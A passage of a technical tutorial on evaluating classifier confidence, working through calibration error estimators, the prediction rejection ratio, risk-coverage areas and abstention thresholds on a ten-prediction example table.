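Neighbours with nearly the same confidence have nearly the same true gap, and their noise is independent, so the product averages to the squared gap, with no noise term to subtract. In the ten-row table, rows 10 and 9 contribute −0.47 × 0.45, and all nine products together give −0.078. A squared error can't be negative, so this result means only that we detected no miscalibration. The method assumes that accuracy changes little between neighbours. Its bias is at most (V + 1)/N, where V is the total amount by which the true gap rises and falls over the range of confidence. Chatterjee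 and Barber also derive a test that, at the usual 5% level, rejects perfect calibration if √N times the estimate, divided by the square root of the average of pᵢ²(1−pᵢ)², exceeds 1.64.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid bins by adding up the differences yᵢ − pᵢ in order of confidence and dividing by N. The running total stays near zero for a calibrated classifier, and the measure is the total's largest distance from zero. For the ten rows, that is 0.094, reached at row 4. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the final total, 0.119, gives 0.79, compared with an average of about 1.25 for a perfectly calibrated classifier with many predictions. The measure needs no settings, which they consider a protection against fudged results. But it doesn't estimate ECE, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel in the running total if they alternate quickly.

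### How the estimators compare

Comparing estimators requires classifiers whose true calibration error is known, but with real data it is unknown. The studies work around this problem in different ways, which partly explains why they disagree.

Roelofs and colleagues found that equally filled bins were less biased than bins of equal width. The debiased estimate did best for perfectly calibrated models and the monotone method for miscalibrated ones. They also used ordinary ECE and the monotone method to choose among three ways of correcting the confidences of each of ten image networks. Ordinary ECE led to the right choice for three networks and the monotone method for seven, though the right choice was itself estimated from smooth curves fitted to the data.

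Posocco and Bonnefoy tested much smaller samples, of 30 to 500 predictions, from 540 classifiers trained on artificial data. They found all estimators poor on the smallest samples and advise against measuring calibration on so little data. For the confidence of the predicted class, equally filled bins alone did worse than the alternatives, probably because their borders shift from sample to sample. A kernel density estimate, which replaces bins with a smooth curve, was best at almost every size, though many estimators were about equal above 300 predictions. This is compatible with the results of Roelofs and colleagues, who looked at the average error over many samples. Posocco and Bonnefoy looked at the error that an estimator exceeds only 5% of the time, which also depends on how much the estimates scatter.

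The broadest benchmark, by Berta and colleagues, covers 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers for tabular data, with test sets of 915 to 10,177 entries. They trained a separate model to learn each classifier's pattern of miscalibration and drew new outcomes from that pattern, so they knew the true error exactly. On two-class problems, most estimators that use the same outcomes for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of cases, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE.

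Even so, plain ECE with 15 equally filled bins was statistically tied with V-ECE for the absolute gap on two-class problems, and estimators of the older type were better at ranking classifiers by calibration on those problems. For the squared gap, V-ECE ranks ahead of the debiased estimate in the main text, but the debiased estimate has the lower average error in the appendix (0.09 against 0.11, where 1 is the worst estimator). The debiased estimate's typical result was also 97% of the true value, while V-ECE's was about half.

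V-ECE has a clearer advantage for full-vector calibration, which bins can hardly measure. It was the most accurate of five estimators on problems with 3 to 26 classes, and it typically measured a little over 70% of the true absolute error. The only existing competing method overestimated the error in 99% of cases.

Chatterjee and Barber compared rankECE with four rules for choosing the number of bins, on artificial data and on four language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative. For the reviews, they drew samples of 100 to 10,000 and treated a debiased estimate from 50,000 reviews as the true value. RankECE came closest to that value for all four models. Ten bins worked for only two of the four, and one bin per 20 predictions always gave values that were too high. They did not compare rankECE with debiased binning, which would have been a harder test.

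For a single ECE on several thousand predictions, 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions are good enough if the noise level is reported with the result. A debiased or ranking-based estimate is better when the classifier is nearly calibrated, because noise inflates ordinary ECE most then. Most of these tests used the probability of one class in a two-class problem. The same estimators work for confidence in the predicted class, with "right" and "wrong" as the two classes, but their accuracy may differ somewhat.

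### Whether a low ECE can hide dangerous overconfidence

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, raise a different problem, which better estimates of ECE wouldn't solve. ECE treats a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy the same at every level of confidence. At a confidence of 0.55, a classifier that is overconfident by 0.05 errs 50% of the time instead of 45%. At 0.95, it errs 10% of the time instead of 5%, so the user sees twice as many errors as expected.

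They propose the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR), which divides each error by the error rate that the classifier had promised:

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-p_i}$$

A calibrated classifier has a CSR of about 1, and overconfidence raises it. In the ten-row table, the wrong answers at 0.91, 0.62 and 0.47 contribute 11.1, 2.6 and 1.9, and dividing their sum by ten gives a CSR of 1.56. These errors are what one would expect from about 16 calibrated predictions rather than ten. If row 4 had been wrong at a confidence of 0.999, CSR would be 100, while ECE with five bins would rise only from 0.080 to 0.089. One prediction cannot change ECE by more than 1/N. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove more generally that, for any test set with at least one error, some assignment of confidences gives an ECE below 1/N and an arbitrarily large CSR.

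To judge whether a CSR above 1 could be chance, they estimate its standard deviation under perfect calibration as

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}}$$

For the ten rows this is 1.04, so the observed CSR lies 0.54 standard deviations above 1. That distance corresponds to a "risk probability" of 0.71, which means that a perfectly calibrated classifier would produce a lower CSR about 71% of the time. The name is misleading, because 0.71 is not the probability that the classifier is overconfident.

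On 15 datasets, classifiers built from many small decision trees had a CSR more than one standard deviation above 1 in six cases. After Platt scaling, which corrects confidences with an S-shaped curve, the number fell to three. After isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase, it rose to 11, and ten of those were more than three standard deviations above 1. This happens because the top step of the staircase assigns a confidence of exactly 1 if it contains only right answers in the data used for fitting, and a single later error then raises the CSR enormously. The result for isotonic regression is hard to explain by chance. Chance could explain the three cases after Platt scaling, because a normally distributed value exceeds its mean by more than one standard deviation about 16% of the time, or in two or three of 15 datasets.

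The criticism is fair, since an average can hide rare but serious errors. But a few errors made with confidence near 1 can determine the whole value of CSR, and it is undefined if any confidence equals 1. It also reflects the confidence of correct answers only through the standard deviation. CSR is best used alongside ECE, to flag very confident errors.

### What the Brier score and log loss add

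The Brier score and the log loss are older measures that need no bins. Applied to confidence, the Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. The log loss is the average of −ln(p) over right answers and −ln(1−p) over wrong ones, taken together:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\ln p_i + \sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\ln(1-p_i)\Big]$$

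The ten rows have a Brier score of 0.178 and a log loss of 0.544, and lower is better for both. The usual multiclass versions work on the full list of probabilities. The multiclass Brier score adds up the squared differences for all classes. The multiclass log loss uses the probability of the correct class, which the ten-row table doesn't include when the prediction is wrong.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a classifier gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Because they are plain averages over predictions, sampling noise doesn't push them up as it does ECE. But neither measures calibration alone. If A is the true accuracy at confidence P, the expected Brier score splits into two parts:

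$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P-Y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(P-A)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[A(1-A)\big]$$

The first part is the squared calibration error. The second part would remain even if one corrected every confidence perfectly. It is small only if the confidences separate answers that are almost always right from answers that are almost always wrong. The log loss splits in the same way, with a different measure of the gap.

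A classifier that is right 70% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.70 has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.210 and its log loss 0.611, both worse than those of the ten rows. Both scores depend on how informative the confidences are, which ECE doesn't measure. A poor Brier score therefore doesn't show whether the confidences are miscalibrated or merely uninformative, which is why Posocco and Bonnefoy consider both scores weak measures of calibration. Huang and colleagues add that networks trained to minimise such scores are often miscalibrated anyway.

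The log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. If the wrong prediction in row 4 had a confidence of 0.999 instead of 0.91, the Brier score would rise only from 0.178 to 0.195, but the log loss would rise from 0.544 to 0.994. The log loss therefore offers some of the protection that CSR is meant to provide, and most machine-learning software already computes it.

### What to report beside the value

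A report should state the number of predictions as well as the number and type of bins, so that a reader can work out the noise level from the formula above. Reporting the average ECE from the simulation of a perfectly calibrated classifier is even better, because the simulation uses the actual confidences and bins.

An interval shows how much the value would vary from one test set to the next. The standard method is the bootstrap, which draws N predictions from the file at random, allowing repeats, computes ECE, does this 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Roelofs and colleagues point out that resampling can reveal the spread of an estimate but not its bias. Each redrawn set also adds more sampling noise, so the interval tends to lie too high. An interval that excludes zero does not prove miscalibration, since ECE is practically never zero. ECE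 should instead be compared with the results for the simulated perfect classifier. Posocco and Bonnefoy apply the bootstrap to a smooth version of the reliability diagram, which gives an interval for the accuracy at each level of confidence.

The direction of the error matters because overconfidence is usually more dangerous than underconfidence. Mean confidence minus accuracy shows the overall direction. Under perfect calibration, this difference has a standard deviation of √(Σpᵢ(1−pᵢ))/N. For the ten rows, the difference is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.12, so the apparent overconfidence may be chance. With 10,000 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.004, a third of the noise in a 15-bin ECE, so the difference is a more sensitive check for general overconfidence. If a classifier is overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others, one can add up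 the ECE contributions of the overconfident and underconfident bins separately. In the ten-bin table, these are 0.186 and 0.106. V-ECE can provide the same split without bins.

Analysts should choose the bins before seeing the results, since otherwise they could try several choices and report the one with the lowest ECE. When comparing two classifiers, they should use the same bins and test inputs for both. It also helps to repeat the calculation with half and twice as many bins. If the ECE changes as much as it does for the ten rows, the test set is too small for the value to mean much.

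## Computing the prediction rejection ratio and choosing a version of it

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how well a classifier's confidence helps identify its wrong answers. Even perfectly calibrated confidence may not help with this. PRR depends only on the order of the confidences, so squaring them all would leave it unchanged, even though well-calibrated confidences would become miscalibrated.

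Two formulas are called the prediction rejection ratio, and both start from a rejection curve. On the ten-row table, one gives 0.52 and the other 0.62, and small differences between programs can move the second value further.

### The rejection curve

In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) imagine a classifier that passes its answers, least confident first, to a human who corrects every error. They plot a curve of the remaining errors, as a share of the whole test set, against the share of answers passed on. They take the method from Malinin's doctoral thesis of the same year and mention a similar approach in a 2017 paper on assessing spoken language.

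For the ten predictions, the errors that remain are as follows:

| Answers rejected | Row rejected last | Errors left, classifier | Errors left, random order (average) | Errors left, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 (wrong) | 2 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 (right) | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 (wrong) | 1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 (right) | 1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 (right) | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 (right) | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
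| 7 | 4 (wrong) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 (right) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 (right) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 (right) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In random order, each rejection removes the same number of errors on average, so the curve is a straight line from the error rate down to zero. The oracle removes one error per rejection, so its curve reaches zero when the share of rejected answers equals the error rate. The classifier's first rejection also removes an error, but its second is row 9, which was correct. It also rejects rows 7, 6 and 5 before it reaches the confident error in row 4.

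### From three areas to one ratio

PRR compares the areas under these curves. To compute an area, divide the error counts by N, add them up with the first and last values counted at half, and multiply by the step width of 1/N. For the classifier this gives (0.15 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.095. The random line has an area of 0.150 and the oracle's curve has an area of 0.045. Then

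$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{classifier}}}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{oracle}}} = \frac{0.150 - 0.095}{0.150 - 0.045} = \frac{0.055}{0.105} = 0.52$$

Rejecting the classifier's least confident predictions first achieves 52% of the improvement over random rejection that a perfect ordering would achieve. This is the all-samples version of PRR, because it divides the number of errors at every step by the total number of predictions, ten.

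PRR is negative when the classifier's curve encloses more area than the random line, which happens if wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. If every wrong answer has higher confidence than every right one, this version of PRR is −1. A score with the wrong sign can also make PRR negative, so the sign is worth checking first. If a program designed to take uncertainty scores is given confidence scores instead, it rejects the most confident answers first, and for the ten rows it would report −0.52.

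Real image classifiers have PRRs higher than 0.52. Malinin and colleagues measured an average PRR of 0.85 for single networks on CIFAR-10, 0.73 on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and 0.71 on TinyImageNet (200 classes). They used the confidence of the predicted class as the score because it depends more directly on the prediction than entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the classes.

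Their results also show that PRR and ECE have little to do with each other. On CIFAR-100, averaging the probabilities of 100 networks cut ECE from 9.3% to 1.2%, but raised PRR only from 0.725 to 0.750. They also trained two kinds of single network to imitate the 100 networks. Both kinds had a PRR of 0.74, but their ECEs were 1.9% and 5.6%.

### Why PRR equals 2 × AUROC − 1

AUROC for error detection is the probability that a random wrong answer is less confident than a random right one. It is an older and more common measure than PRR. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the all-samples version of PRR is the same measure on a different scale:

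$$\mathrm{PRR} = 2 \times \mathrm{AUROC} - 1$$

To prove this, let W be the number of wrong answers and R the number of right ones, so that N = W + R, and assume for now that no two confidences are equal. For each wrong answer, let m be the number of answers that the classifier rejects before it. The wrong answer counts as an error at the start and after each of those m rejections, but stops counting once it is rejected, so it adds (m + ½)/N² to the area under the curve.

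Now add this up over all the wrong answers. Some of the m earlier rejections are themselves wrong answers. Each pair of wrong answers produces one such case, which makes W(W − 1)/2 in total, and together with the W halves this comes to W²/2. The remaining earlier rejections are right answers that were less confident than a wrong one. Their total is D, the number of wrong–right pairs in the wrong order. Hence

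$$A = \frac{W^2/2 + D}{N^2}$$

The oracle has D = 0. A random order puts half of the W × R pairs in the wrong order on average, so its D is WR/2. When we insert these values into the ratio of areas, N² and W²/2 cancel, and

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{WR/2 - D}{WR/2} = 1 - \frac{2D}{WR}$$

D/(WR) is the share of pairs in the wrong order, which is 1 − AUROC, and the identity follows.

The table has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Row 10 has lower confidence than all seven right answers, row 8 than six of them, and row 4 than only three. That makes 16 pairs in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 16/21 = 0.762 and a PRR of 2 × 0.762 − 1 = 0.52. Any software that computes AUROC can therefore be used to compute this PRR, with the wrong answers marked as the cases to detect and 1 minus the confidence as the score.

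Lenders have long used the same relation. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (Tasche, 2009) proves it for the accuracy ratio, a standard measure of credit scores. To compute this ratio, a bank ranks its borrowers from the lowest score upwards and plots the share of all later defaulters it has reached so far. It then divides the area between this curve and the line for a random ranking by the same area for a perfect score. If we treat defaulters as wrong answers and the score as confidence, the bank's curve shows the share of errors removed and the rejection curve shows the errors left, so the ratio of areas is the same.

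### What independence from the error rate means

Tasche concludes from the identity that the accuracy ratio doesn't depend on the share of defaulters. Likewise, PRR doesn't depend on the error rate. Suppose each right answer in the table were replaced by ten with about the same confidence. The error rate would fall from 30% to 4%, but 160 of 210 pairs would be in the correct order, the same proportion as before, so PRR would still be 0.52.

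Many papers on error detection report the area under the precision-recall curve. Malinin and colleagues chose PRR instead because that area equals the error rate for a random ordering, so worse classifiers tend to get better scores. On CIFAR-10, single networks with an 8.0% error rate scored 48.2 on this measure, while 100 networks combined, with a 6.2% error rate, scored 43.9. PRR ranked the combined networks higher, at 0.868 against 0.846.

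The independence holds only if the confidence distributions of wrong and right answers both stay the same, and improving a classifier usually changes at least one of them. Suppose the classifier had got row 10 right at the same confidence of 0.47. It would have two errors instead of three before any rejection, and the same number as the old classifier after each rejection, so it would never do worse. But only 9 of the 16 wrong–right pairs would now be in the correct order, and PRR would drop from 0.52 to 0.125, because the classifier no longer makes the error that was easiest to catch.

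PRR alone is therefore a bad basis for choosing between two classifiers. It describes only a classifier's confidence, so a reader also needs each classifier's accuracy.

### The quality of the answers that remain

The all-samples version counts each rejected answer as correct. This suits a hospital in which a doctor takes over every rejected scan. If the rejected cases simply go unanswered, a user may care more about the quality of the answers that remain. The retained-set version, common in work on language models, measures this. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* gives the formula. After k rejections, the mean quality of the remaining answers is

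$$Q(k) = \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=1}^{N-k} q_i$$

where the answers run from the most to the least confident and qᵢ is the quality of answer i. For a classifier, the quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so Q(k) is the accuracy on the retained set. The next step is to average Q over all the rejection levels, for the classifier, for random rejection and for the oracle, and to form the ratio

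$$\mathrm{PRR}_{\text{retained}} = \frac{\bar{Q}_{\text{classifier}} - \bar{Q}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{Q}_{\text{oracle}} - \bar{Q}_{\text{random}}}$$

On the ten rows, the classifier's accuracy after zero to nine rejections is 0.70, 0.78, 0.75, 0.86, 0.83, 0.80, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, which averages 0.847. The oracle's accuracy is 0.70, 0.78, 0.875 and then 1 for the rest, which averages 0.935. Random rejection leaves accuracy at 0.70. The ratio is therefore (0.847 − 0.70)/(0.935 − 0.70) = 0.147/0.235, or 0.62. Unlike the all-samples curve, this one can get worse as more rows are rejected. The fourth to sixth rejections remove correct answers while the error in row 4 remains, so accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.75.

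The retained-set version can differ between classifiers with the same accuracy and AUROC. If the three errors are the 3rd, 9th and 10th most confident answers, five pairs are in the wrong order, as in the table. The all-samples PRR is therefore again 0.52, while the retained-set PRR is 0.54. If the errors are instead the 6th, 7th and 9th most confident answers, the all-samples PRR is still 0.52, but the retained-set PRR is 0.71. The retained-set formula penalizes an error near the top of the ranking far more heavily, because the error remains until very few other answers are left.

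The retained-set PRR also varies with the error rate, though not by much in this example. With ten copies of each right answer, it rises from 0.62 to 0.66. It can also fall below −1, and would be −1.40 if the three most confident answers in the table were the wrong ones.

Both versions also work when answers receive graded quality scores instead of being marked right or wrong. The all-samples version then adds up the loss on the remaining answers instead of counting errors, and the oracle rejects the worst answers first. The identity with AUROC no longer applies, because it needs exactly two outcomes. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* scores each sentence graph by its similarity to the correct one and estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between alternative graphs. The best of six programs had an average retained-set PRR of only 0.265. Another program's PRR was negative when the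 estimate used ten alternatives, which means that rejecting the graphs with the highest estimated uncertainty lowered the average quality of the rest.

A score can rank answers well by one measure of quality and badly by another. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, studied programs that identify molecules from mass spectra. These programs predict which substructures a molecule contains, then rank candidate molecules from a database. Uncertainty about the candidates was the best guide to whether the program found the correct molecule, while uncertainty about the substructures was the best guide to how accurately it predicted them. A PRR on graded outcomes is therefore hard to interpret unless the quality measure is named.

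### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Research on abstention presents the same information as a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk, the error rate among the answers kept, against coverage, the share of answers kept. For right-or-wrong outcomes, selective risk is 1 − Q, so this is the retained-set curve flipped vertically and horizontally. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. For the ten rows it is 0.153. A random order would give the error rate, 0.300, and the oracle would give 0.065.

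AURC mixes the accuracy of the classifier with the quality of the ranking. Excess AURC subtracts the oracle's value, which leaves 0.088 here. The hope was to remove the influence of accuracy, but Galil and colleagues, among others, showed that some of it remains. Normalised AURC goes a step further and divides the excess by the distance between random and oracle. That makes 0.088/0.235, or 0.376, which is exactly 1 minus the retained-set PRR:

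$$\mathrm{PRR}_{\text{retained}} = \frac{\text{error rate} - \mathrm{AURC}}{\text{error rate} - \mathrm{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}} = \frac{0.300 - 0.153}{0.300 - 0.065} = 0.62$$

A reader can convert a published AURC into a retained-set PRR if the paper also gives the error rate, because the error rate and the size of the test set determine the oracle's AURC.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewrite AURC as an error rate in which each error has a weight. The weight depends only on the error's place t in the ranking, counted from the most confident answer:

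$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{wrong answers}} \left(\frac{1}{t} + \frac{1}{t+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

An error in place t belongs to every retained set with at least t members, and it raises the error rate of a set of size s by 1/s. The error's weight is the sum of these increases. The errors in rows 4, 8 and 10 have weights of 1.10, 0.34 and 0.10, and a tenth of their sum gives the AURC, 0.153. The weights average 1 over all the places, so a random order has an AURC equal to the error rate.

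For a large test set, the weight of an error approaches −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with lower confidence. The weight is 0.7 for an error in the middle of the ranking, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th, and it has no upper limit. Among 10,000 predictions, an error in the most confident one has nearly ten times the average weight.

### The criticism of AURC and the proposed replacement

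*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) treats these weights as a defect. It argues that selective risk suits a system with a fixed threshold, whose users want to know how likely an accepted answer is to be wrong. Averaging it over all thresholds makes less sense, because the set of accepted answers changes with the threshold. The paper proposes averaging the generalized risk instead, which is the probability that an answer is both accepted and wrong. At a coverage of 0.4 in the table, the selective risk is 1 in 4 and the generalized risk is 1 in 10.

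The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve is called AUGRC, and Traub and colleagues derive a formula for it:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\cdot a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

where a is the accuracy. For the ten rows this is (5/21) × 0.21 + 0.045, or 0.095. That is the area under the classifier's rejection curve from the start of this section, and not by coincidence. The errors left after rejection, as a share of the whole test set, are the accepted wrong answers, so the two curves are identical except for their direction. Traub and colleagues themselves note that Malinin and Gales had already used curves of this kind in 2020. The all-samples PRR is AUGRC on a scale from random to oracle:

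$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a) - \mathrm{AUGRC}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,(1-a)}$$

PRR and AUGRC always rank equally accurate classifiers in the same order. Higher accuracy in itself improves AUGRC but not PRR. In the example where row 10 is classified correctly, PRR falls from 0.52 to 0.125, while AUGRC improves slightly, from 0.095 to 0.090.

AUGRC is also the probability that a randomly drawn answer is wrong and more confident than a second random answer. Traub and colleagues describe it as the chance that two random answers are both wrong, or that only one is wrong and it is the more confident one. That chance is twice AUGRC, or 0.19 for the table. When every answer is wrong, for example, the chance is 1, while AUGRC is ½, its maximum.

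They object to AURC mainly because it can give the worse of two systems the better score. In a constructed example with 20 predictions, the system with the better AURC has lower accuracy and lower AUROC. A milder case is possible with ten predictions, three of them wrong. If the errors are the 6th, 7th and 8th most confident answers, 15 of the 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer are in the correct order, compared with 16 if the errors are the 3rd, 9th and 10th. Yet the first ordering has the better AURC, at 0.146 against 0.174, and the better retained-set PRR, at 0.65 against 0.54.

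This objection is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that AUROC defines a good ranking. AURC improves whenever a wrong answer swaps places with a less confident right one, and it improves more when the swap is near the top of the ranking. Someone who keeps only the most confident tenth of the answers has good reason to care most about errors there.

Traub and colleagues compared two confidence scores on real images from CIFAR-10, each with its own trained network. The first was a score that the network learns during training as an option to abstain, and the second was the entropy of predictions averaged over several randomly thinned copies of a network. The first system had the higher accuracy and AUROC, but the second had the better AURC because the first made a few very confident errors. Four of its 446 errors produced the first four peaks in its selective risk, up to a coverage of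 27%. The images behind both systems' most confident errors were ambiguous or had incorrect labels, so flaws in the test set may worsen a classifier's AURC.

Traub and colleagues then ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets by both measures. The top three scores differed between the measures on five of the six datasets. When they repeated the ranking on 500 resampled test sets, the order within each measure was mostly stable. Plain confidence performed well, and no other score beat it in every setting.

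The changes in rank show that the choice of measure can matter, but not how much, because many of the scores were almost tied. On a set of photographed digits, nine of the 13 had an AUGRC between 0.00338 and 0.00347, so a tiny change could reorder them. The significance tests don't show how much the choice matters either, because they treat the resampled test sets as separate observations, and with enough resamples from one test set almost any difference becomes significant.

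### Stopping at half the test set

Evaluations of language models often end the rejection curve at 50%, because few people would use a system that withholds most of its answers and because the far end of the retained-set curve is computed from only a few predictions. For the ten rows, the retained-set averages over zero to five rejections are 0.786 for the classifier, 0.892 for the oracle and 0.700 for random rejection, which gives a PRR of 0.45 instead of 0.62.

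The limit also changes which errors matter. The table below compares the original ten rows with a variant in which row 1 is wrong and row 4 is right.

| Version of PRR | Original rows | Error in row 1 instead of row 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All-samples, full curve | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| All-samples, up to 50% rejection | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Retained-set, full curve | 0.62 | −0.16 |
| Retained-set, up to 50% rejection | 0.45 | 0.45 |

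In the variant, the classifier's most confident answer is wrong. The full retained-set score falls so far that the confidence appears worse than useless, although two of the three errors still have very low confidence. With a limit of 50%, neither version's score changes, because an error anywhere in the upper half of the ranking stays in the retained set throughout.

A truncated PRR therefore doesn't distinguish a fairly confident error from an extremely confident one, a difference that matters in safety-critical uses. It is a good choice if the system will answer at least half of its inputs. The identity with AUROC holds only for the full curve, so a truncated all-samples PRR of 0.48 can't be converted to an AUROC.

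For a classifier with right-or-wrong outcomes, the full all-samples version is the best default. It has a simple interpretation in terms of pairs, doesn't depend on the error rate in the sense explained above, and requires the fewest decisions about details. The retained-set version is useful for comparing results with papers that report it, or when only a small share of the answers will be kept. The threshold must be chosen separately, because an area under a curve doesn't determine how high to set it.

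### Conventions to state with the result

A reported prediction rejection ratio should first state the version and the rejection limit, because changing these alone moves the value for the ten rows between 0.45 and 0.62. It should also include the number of wrong answers and the accuracy.

Computing PRR requires a rule for tied confidences. Many programs sort the confidences and leave equal ones in the order of the file, so PRR depends on how the file happens to be arranged. If the file stored only the first decimal, rows 1 to 4 would all have a confidence of 0.9. The all-samples PRR would then be 0.52 if the program rejected row 4 first among them and 0.24 if it rejected row 4 last. The usual remedy counts each tied wrong–right pair as half correct, which gives 0.38. For either version, replacing the outcome of every tied answer with the average outcome of its group gives the average PRR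 over all possible orders.

Tasche shows that the accuracy ratio can be badly wrong without such a rule. Under the textbook definition for continuous scores, a score that is the same for every borrower gets a value of 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of defaulters. At a default rate of 30%, this uninformative score gets 1.43, while a perfect score would get 1. Counting tied pairs as half gives the correct value of zero and restores the identity with AUROC.

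In the retained-set version, rejecting all ten rows leaves nothing, so the accuracy at the endpoint is zero divided by zero. Omitting this point gives a ratio of 0.62. Setting it to 1 for the classifier and the oracle while keeping the random line at 0.70 gives 0.67. Omitting it and giving the first and last remaining points half weight gives 0.60. The all-samples version doesn't have this problem because its three curves share the same start and end values. With thousands of predictions, the differences become small.

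The random baseline should be the exact average over all rejection orders, which is a straight line for the all-samples version and the overall accuracy for the retained-set version. Some programs instead shuffle the predictions once and use the resulting curve. For the ten rows, the area under such a curve has a standard deviation of 0.044, about 80% of the classifier's gain of 0.055 over random rejection.

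Finally, PRR needs an interval. It has one advantage over ECE here, since an uninformative confidence gets an all-samples PRR of zero on average and noise doesn't push the value upwards. But it can still be far off in either direction. For an uninformative confidence without ties, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{N+1}{3WR}}$$

When errors are rare, this is close to 1/√(3W), so the precision depends on the number of wrong answers and hardly at all on the size of the test set. With 500 errors among 10,000 predictions, the standard deviation is about 0.03. With 20 errors, it is about 0.13. Tasche points out that lenders often have fewer than 20 defaults a year. People testing a very accurate classifier have similarly few errors to measure.

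We can't tell from these ten rows whether the confidence is informative. Three errors can be placed among ten rows in 120 ways, and 16 of those give an all-samples PRR of 0.52 or more, so a random ranking would score at least this well 13% of the time.

The bootstrap provides an interval for either version, as it does for ECE, but each redrawn set needs its own random and oracle values because the number of errors varies. About 3% of the sets drawn from the ten rows would contain no errors, which would leave PRR undefined. If this happens more than very rarely, the test set has too few errors for a useful PRR. To compare two classifiers, one should draw the same inputs for both and report an interval for the difference, which is usually narrower than the separate intervals suggest.

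## Setting a confidence threshold for abstention

PRR averages a classifier's performance over every rejection rate, but a deployed system uses one threshold. Two classifiers with the same PRR can perform differently at that threshold. For example, the classifier in the ten-row table, with errors in places 4, 8 and 10 of the confidence ranking, has the same all-samples PRR as one with errors in places 6, 7 and 9. If both keep their five most confident answers, the first makes one error and the second makes none. If both keep seven, the first still makes one and the second makes two.

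Conversely, a higher PRR may bring no benefit at a given threshold. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) compared several scores for deciding which answers of a CIFAR-10 classifier to keep. Plain confidence had an AUROC for error detection of 0.923 (a PRR of 0.85), while a score that combined it with two other signals had 0.881 (a PRR of 0.76). When the classifier kept 90% of the 10,000 test images, plain confidence let through 283 errors and the combined score 286. When it kept 50%, they let through 8 and 34 respectively.

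### The remaining error rate and the remaining accuracy rate

Once there is a threshold, each prediction is either certain (confidence at or above the threshold) or uncertain, and either correct or incorrect. A threshold of 0.65 divides the ten rows as follows:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 (rows 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7) | 1 (row 9) |
| Incorrect | 1 (row 4) | 2 (rows 8, 10) |

Henne and colleagues introduced two rates based on these outcomes for safety-critical systems, such as a car that switches to a fallback mode when its classifier is uncertain. The most dangerous outcome is a certain but incorrect prediction, because it doesn't trigger the fallback. The remaining error rate (RER), which is the generalized risk under another name, is the share of such predictions among all N predictions. But a classifier that was never certain would keep the car in fallback mode permanently,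 so they also measure the remaining accuracy rate (RAR), the share of predictions that are both certain and correct:

$$\mathrm{RER} = \frac{\text{certain and incorrect}}{N} \qquad \mathrm{RAR} = \frac{\text{certain and correct}}{N}$$

At a threshold of 0.65, RER is 0.10 and RAR is 0.60. Together they give the coverage, 0.70. Selective risk counts the same errors as RER but divides them by the number of predictions kept, so it is 1 in 7, or 0.14. In general,

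$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathrm{RER}}{\mathrm{RER} + \mathrm{RAR}}$$

Other thresholds give these values:

| Threshold | Predictions kept | RER | RAR | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 0.65 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 0.85 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.92 | 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

Raising the threshold can never increase RER, but it can increase selective risk, as it does here between 0.65 and 0.90.

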